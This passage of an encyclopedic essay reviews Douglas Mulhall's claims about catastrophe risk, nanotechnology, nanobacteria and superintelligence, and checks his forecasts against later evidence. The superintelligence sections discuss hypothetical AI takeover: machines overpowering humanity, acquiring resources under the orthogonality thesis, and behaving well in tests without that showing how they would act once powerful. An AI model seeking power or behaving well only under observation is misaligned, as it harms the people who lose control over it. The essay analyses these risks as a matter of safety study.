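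Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with machines that forage and replicate by themselves, which would rule out Mulhall's volcano-fighters. But he still proposed a molecular defence against hostile dust, using machines that clean the air with very fine nets and cannot copy themselves. A million launch sites would each release 88 kilograms of these machines, which would sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day.

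This is a better model for Mulhall's purposes. Factories would do the multiplying, and the machines they released would be unable to copy themselves. Howe's objection would be weaker but would still apply, because a factory that could make 88,000 tonnes of defensive machines could also make weapons.

### Later estimates and tests

Later estimates support Howe's view of priorities. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes and about 1 in 6 from human activity. These are personal judgements, but the second figure is more than 1,600 times the first, so human activity would still be the much larger risk even if that ratio were a hundred times too high.

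The results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament support the same conclusion. Specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 6%, and forecasters with strong records put it at about 1%. Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at less than 1 in 10,000.

Ord's individual estimates give Mulhall more support. Ord put the risk from supervolcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 and from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million, so a giant eruption was a better example than Bostrom's list suggests. Nanotechnology also no longer ranks at the top. Ord's largest figures for particular technologies were 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and he gave nanotechnology no figure of its own.

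Mulhall's claim that only molecular technology could stop an asteroid looked weak even in 2002. Bostrom had already written in his paper that a rocket with a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid if astronomers saw it in time. *If disaster nears, do you*, a book review in Times Higher Education, cites a calculation by Matt Genge of Imperial College London that the thrust of a small car engine could divert a one-kilometre asteroid if applied for long enough. The same method would not work on a two-kilometre asteroid.

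NASA tried a simpler method, without molecular machines, on 26 September 2022. Its DART spacecraft, weighing a little over half a tonne, hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit, previously 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. DART showed that people can move a small asteroid, but a large one would need a far bigger push or many years of warning. A one-kilometre asteroid has about 240 times the volume of Dimorphos, and one the size of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs has more than 200,000 times.

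Mulhall could reply that a disaster doesn't have to threaten the species to be worth preventing. Bostrom would agree, since he wrote that calling a global disaster "endurable" does not make it acceptable or minor. On 26 December 2004, in the same month as Howe's review, an earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean that killed about 230,000 people in 14 countries. Howe's joke about readers who enjoy "gargantuan tidal waves" now reads badly. A ranking of extinction risks would give the tsunami no weight, which is a good reason not to use such a ranking as a guide to disasters in general.

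The tsunami also greatly strengthened the case for the warning system Mulhall had suggested nearly two years earlier. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, long enough for many people to walk to higher ground if anyone had warned them. American researchers already had pressure sensors on the floor of the Pacific that could detect a passing tsunami, but the Indian Ocean had no such network. Countries around it began operating a warning system in 2006, using seismometers, tide gauges and ordinary sea-floor sensors.

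## Smarter-than-human machines: Mulhall's warnings from 2002 to 2009

Mulhall expected that people would soon share the world with machines more intelligent than themselves. In *Our Molecular Future* he called these machines Robo sapiens, a name the photographer Peter Menzel and the writer Faith D'Aluisio had already used in 2000 as the title of a book about robots. According to *Publishers Weekly*, Mulhall argued that society would have to deal with "robot rights".

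The best reason for giving such robots rights is that they would feel, and people could wrong a robot that suffers. But robots that can build more of themselves could soon outvote everyone else. The sociologist James Hughes argued that citizenship should depend on being a person, human or not, meaning a thinking being with a sense of self and lasting interests. A Robo sapiens would pass this test, and Hughes thought great apes met many of the criteria too. However, nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a robot feels anything or only behaves as if it does.

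On Coast to Coast AM in July 2002, Mulhall said that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2030. Bell pressed him on whether people were preparing their own evolutionary replacement. According to the show's notes on what appears to be the same broadcast, Mulhall thought machines might be the next step in human evolution, and that people were perhaps already turning into cyborgs through their personal technology. He also told a caller that drugs, nanobots and direct connections to the brain could expand its untapped capacity. The idea that the brain has a large unused reserve is a popular myth, though implants or drugs might still improve the parts people do use.

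He discussed the "inevitability of self-aware computers" on another programme, according to Coast to Coast AM's *Nanotech Developments*. Self-awareness is different from intelligence. A machine could outwit people without being aware of anything, and it would be no less dangerous.

In February 2005 Mulhall described two possible futures on Coast to Coast AM. In one, a central power controls everyone, like the Borg, the cyborg collective in *Star Trek*. In the other, the human species quickly branches into many combinations of human and artificial intelligence. He pointed to eye implants as a sign that people and machines were already merging. The second future could easily turn into the first if one branch got far enough ahead of the rest.

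### The lecture of July 2005

Mulhall gave his fullest known account of superintelligence in a lecture on 20 July 2005, at a workshop hosted by the Terasem Movement in Lincoln, Vermont. The movement's president, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, also edited the journal that printed the lecture in 2006.

Mulhall expected superintelligence within 25 to 35 years, between 2030 and 2040. He called it both the biggest benefit and the biggest risk ahead, but said far more about the risk. The new intelligence might be a machine, an enhanced human or a mixture. Since not all of the world's six billion people could be enhanced at once, he thought some would inevitably end up on "the second rung".

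He illustrated what that might mean with the European conquest of the Americas, drawing on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. Engineered germs and intelligence, he said, would be the guns, germs and steel of the future. He asked whether people would be "the next Incas", with their leaders held for ransom and conquistadors on the doorstep.

He overstated the history. He said that settlers had wiped out all the peoples of a quarter of the world's surface, but the Americas make up about a quarter of its land, not its surface, and millions of people still speak Quechua, the language of the Inca empire. The comparison also supports a slightly different warning from his, that a small group with a technical lead can quickly overpower a large society that is divided and unprepared. Francisco Pizarro's men were no more intelligent than the Incas, but they had better weapons, they arrived after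 an epidemic and a civil war, and thousands of local people who resented Inca rule fought beside them. This warning fits Mulhall's enhanced humans better than it fits a machine that thinks in ways people cannot follow.

Mulhall also compared people to monkeys, which he said had unwittingly contributed the DNA that led to humans and still have no idea how humans think. People might understand a superintelligence just as poorly. Humans and today's monkeys actually descend from common ancestors, but his point about understanding doesn't depend on the biology. The comparison fails in another respect, because people choose how to build their machines and can test them before relying on them, while monkeys had no say in what humans became.

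Mulhall saw this opportunity and asked whether there was any way to program ethics into superintelligent beings. He said that if people did not, they might end up "on the garbage pile", but he gave no method. Most AI systems today learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so developers have to train good behaviour into them. *Future Technologies, Today's Choices*, a Greenpeace report from about 2003, already noted that with systems of this kind, called neural networks, it is very hard to understand their internal reasoning or to get an explanation for a particular conclusion. A developer can therefore see that a system behaves well in tests without knowing whether it would do so once it had real power.

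He also expected several kinds of superintelligence to exist together, some in computers and some attached to human brains. Some might be friendly and others not, and they might go to war with each other. Rivals could in principle restrain one another and leave weaker parties some room, but the conquest of Peru is a discouraging precedent. Pizarro's followers were fighting a civil war among themselves within a few years, and the Incas gained little from it.

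### Earlier warnings about second place

Mulhall wrongly told his audience that no one had faced up to the possibility of "something or someone above us", and that the idea was absent from writing about posthumans. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler had suggested that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

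By the 1990s the idea of smarter-than-human machines was common among people who wrote about robots. The roboticist Hans Moravec was forecasting what Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, called the "eventual retirement of humanity". In his *Wired* essay, Joy quoted Moravec on how mammals from the north displaced nearly all of South America's marsupials after land joined the continents. Joy and Kurzweil discussed machines more intelligent than people on the Hoover Institution's programme *Future Shock* (2001), recorded in December 2001. In the same month, Nanotechnology Now (2001) interviewed Bostrom and listed two of his papers, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and *When Machines Outsmart Humans*.

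Mulhall had probably heard some of this in person. In September 2000 he was on the programme of a Foresight Nanotech Institute conference, with a talk on how nanotechnology could help the environment. The speaker immediately before him, on the Singularity, was Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer and mathematician who popularised the term.

A more generous reading is that Mulhall meant practical preparation, since he went on to ask how people should prepare for the second rung. That question had certainly received less attention than the prediction itself, but Hughes took it up at the same workshop, asking how unenhanced humans could live with posthumans and AIs without a civil war. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had written at book length in 2001 about how to give a self-improving AI goals that would keep it friendly. He also warned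 against assuming such a machine would react to people as another person would.

### Proving that humans are worth keeping

Mulhall's own plan depends on that assumption. He imagined superintelligent beings looking back at human conduct and asking, "What were they thinking?" They would see a civilisation that burned oil despite having alternatives, killed billions of animals to feed unnecessary appetites, and waited for people to fall ill instead of removing the causes of disease. He wanted people to replace oil, find substitutes for animal protein and eradicate the worst diseases to show these beings that humans were "worth keeping around".

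The most serious objection is Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. A superintelligence that wanted only to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could understand perfectly well that people had given up meat and cured heart disease, and still have no reason to keep them alive. It might want their land and energy for its computers. Bostrom argued that many goals would lead a machine to acquire resources in this way.

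Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom answered that a machine could know such truths without being motivated by them. But his thesis covers only which goals are possible, not which are likely. A superintelligence that began as a human being would probably keep some human values, and Mulhall explicitly included enhanced humans. A machine trained on human writing might also pick up some of those values. Mulhall's plan makes more sense for these minds than for one with a goal like calculating the digits of pi.

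But even a judge with recognisably human values could decide wrongly. Reform would not erase the historical record, and a being that cared deeply about animals might decide that the safest course was to take power away from the species that had slaughtered them. Mulhall also said that people would have "no capacity to influence" these beings. If that were true, good behaviour would not influence them either. But if engineers could influence them while building them, giving them good values would be a much surer protection than hoping to impress them later.

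Still, his three reforms are worthwhile whatever a superintelligence might think of them. Mulhall also favored the medical reform because, he said, something would inevitably go wrong with nanotechnology, and people would accept the mishap more readily if the technology had already saved lives.

Mulhall's forecast about oil was right in its general direction but wrong about the technology. He told the workshop that Nanosolar, a Californian company, would soon sell rolls of thin solar film that were about five times as efficient as any cell on the market, and cheaper. Taken literally, the film would have turned well over half of sunlight into electricity, about twice the theoretical limit for an ordinary single-layer cell. Nanosolar closed in 2013. The "solar paint" that Coast to Coast AM had told listeners to expect in stores by 2006 did not arrive either. Solar power became cheap anyway,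 because manufacturers kept improving ordinary silicon panels.

Meat has changed much less. Companies have sold small amounts of meat grown from animal cells since 2020, but farmers still slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year.

### The trouble with nanobacteria

Mulhall's most specific claims were about disease, and these had the weakest evidence. He wanted work in nanotechnology to focus on calcification, the build-up of calcium phosphate in arteries and organs, which he linked to heart disease, cancer and ageing. He believed "nanobacteria" caused much of this build-up.

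Finnish researchers had reported these particles in the 1990s. They were far smaller than ordinary bacteria, built themselves mineral shells and seemed to multiply in the laboratory. By 2005 Mulhall accepted that the name was wrong, since they were neither bacteria nor viruses and appeared to have too little DNA to reproduce normally. But he still described them as self-replicating and thought they might be an extremely primitive form of life.

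There was already good reason for doubt. In 2000 John Cisar and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health found that the DNA supposedly from nanobacteria matched that of a common bacterial contaminant. They also proposed that nonliving molecules could start the mineral forming, and that its tiny crystals seeded more when researchers moved some to a fresh dish, which would explain the apparent multiplying.

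In 2008 Jan Martel and John Ding-E Young made calcium carbonate particles that closely resembled nanobacteria, and some looked like dividing cells. They could alter the particles' growth by changing the chemistry of the solution. Particles from human blood still appeared after doses of radiation that should have killed any organism, and the researchers found no bacterial DNA. The antibodies meant to identify nanobacteria reacted with albumin, an ordinary blood protein. The same year, Didier Raoult and colleagues concluded that the particles were combinations of mineral and fetuin, another blood protein.

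Calcification is real, and the 2005 study that Mulhall cited did find that calcium phosphate crystals provoke inflammation in immune cells. But the study tested cells in a laboratory, and he presented it as proof of what happens in heart disease. The treatment he had described in 2002 stripped off the calcium coating and then attacked the organism inside with antibiotics. If there is no organism, the antibiotics have nothing to kill, so the treatment was also undermined when nanobacteria were discredited. The Lifeboat Foundation lists a 2023 book by Mulhall, *The Story of NanobacTX*, about a treatment that grew out of the nanobacteria research.

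### Weapons from a small room

In September 2007 Mulhall spoke in Tucson, Arizona, at a conference of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research and advocacy group. IEET's *CRNano Conference Presentations* (2007) lists his talk as "Energy, ecology, and planetary engineering", which suggests it was closer to his environmental work than to AI.

Mulhall returned to the subject of dangerous technology in July 2008, in a Terasem lecture he gave in the virtual world Second Life. *Cryonic Enabling Technology and the Bioweapons Risks* (Mulhall, 2009) is the printed version. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Mulhall worried that the technology needed to repair their cells could also produce weapons.

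Like Joy, he thought a handful of people could develop such weapons in secret, and argued that ordinary policing would therefore fail. He had said on Coast to Coast AM in 2005 that two or three talented people in a very small room could develop nanotechnology. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, needs a huge industrial base, and its radioactivity helps inspectors track it. He thought the nuclear treaties were slowly failing even with these advantages, as more countries acquired the bomb.

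The slowness had made people complacent. Governments exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons in the open air before deciding that this was unwise, and society survived. Mulhall warned that the first open-air test of an engineered virus could be a catastrophe. This is his best argument about control, because regulators usually learn from accidents, and they can't do that when the first accident is too large to recover from.

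The small-room argument is stronger for viruses than for nanotechnology in general. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation*, wrote that many nations and organisations already had the knowledge and tools to begin a bioweapons programme. In 2008, nobody could build a self-replicating nanomachine in a room of any size. The argument also doesn't fit the leading AI systems of 2026, which companies train in enormous data centres that use a great deal of power. Until training is finished, these systems are closer to the argument's nuclear example. After that, anyone who obtains a copy of a system can run it with far less equipment.

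Mulhall saw the record on nanoparticles as a warning. Scientists had raised possible health effects at a 2001 Institute of Medicine workshop where he spoke. By 2008, studies in mice had found that some long carbon nanotubes behave much like asbestos, yet hundreds of products containing nanoparticles were already on sale. He compared industry's reassurances to those of asbestos companies forty-five years earlier. In 2014, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

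The rules were part of the problem. At a seminar summarised in Resources for the Future's *Nanotechnology and Nature*, Jennifer Sass pointed out that most American regulations apply only above a certain volume or mass, which very small particles may never reach. The government planned to spend $60 million on nanotechnology risk research in 2008, out of a programme of about $1.5 billion a year.

Governments might be stricter about a self-replicating weapon than about nanoparticles, which may take decades to harm anyone, because officials tend to take sudden dangers more seriously. But nanoparticles are easier to regulate, because they come from factories that inspectors can visit and companies that regulators can fine. Governments that struggle to regulate nanoparticles are unlikely to be able to control a weapon made in a hidden laboratory.

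Mulhall thought that only a global regime could manage the risk. In the last part of his lecture, *Cryonic Enabling Technology and the Bioweapons Risk* (Mulhall, 2009), he backed an international body that Rothblatt had proposed in 2005. It would control the patents on self-replicating technology and, to some extent, the basic research. Its laboratories would compete with one another, and member states would enforce its exclusive rights at home. At the same workshop in 2008, Rothblatt added a smaller-scale tool for approving self-replicating nanotechnology. She modelled it on the Asilomar guidelines, under which biologists match their precautions to the risk of an experiment.

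The treaty would do little about the people Mulhall feared most. Patents and licensed laboratories can restrain companies and universities, but two or three people working in secret would ignore both. He himself said that dictatorships don't play by the rules and that national security depends on secrecy. Sean Howard had put more faith in existing institutions, arguing in Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* that the international arms-control system should take on nanotechnology. But inspectors in that system would also struggle to detect secret work.

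Mulhall seems to have known that a treaty would not be enough, since he also called for ways for individuals to protect themselves against engineered viruses, such as by strengthening their immune systems. This protection would work even if nobody found the laboratory that made the virus. But he was wrong about the timetable. In 2008 he said that a self-replicator was "very close now", but nobody has built one.

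### His dates for superintelligence, seen from 2026

Mulhall's dates for AI have held up much better. More than 800 people attended the Singularity Summit in New York in 2009. Forbes (2009) reported that Kurzweil expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2029, while others thought it would take another 40 to 100 years, which would be between 2049 and 2109. Mulhall's range of 2030 to 2040 was close to Kurzweil's date and earlier than the others.

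*Future Technologies, Today's Choices*, a careful report from about 2003, was sceptical about human-level AI. It called the technology's future "highly uncertain" and found that no industry had a strong motive to develop it. The judgement about industry now looks badly mistaken, since the world's largest technology companies are competing to develop human-level AI.

Superintelligence had not arrived by December 2026. The strongest AI systems could outperform most specialists at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but were still unreliable at other work. Kurzweil still predicts that artificial general intelligence, which can match people across all mental tasks, will arrive by 2029, according to *Ray Kurzweil*. AI researchers as a group have been more cautious. In a survey of more than 2,700 of them in late 2023, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform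 people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at about 2060, so their forecasts were moving quickly towards Mulhall's range even before the most recent advances.

The route has differed from the one he described because engineers trained neural networks on silicon chips, which factories still etch in bulk, and did not need assemblers. Human enhancement has also lagged behind the machines. Brain implants let some paralysed people control a computer, but they have not made anyone superintelligent.

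Artificial intelligence appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's profile of Mulhall only in the title of the 2002 book.
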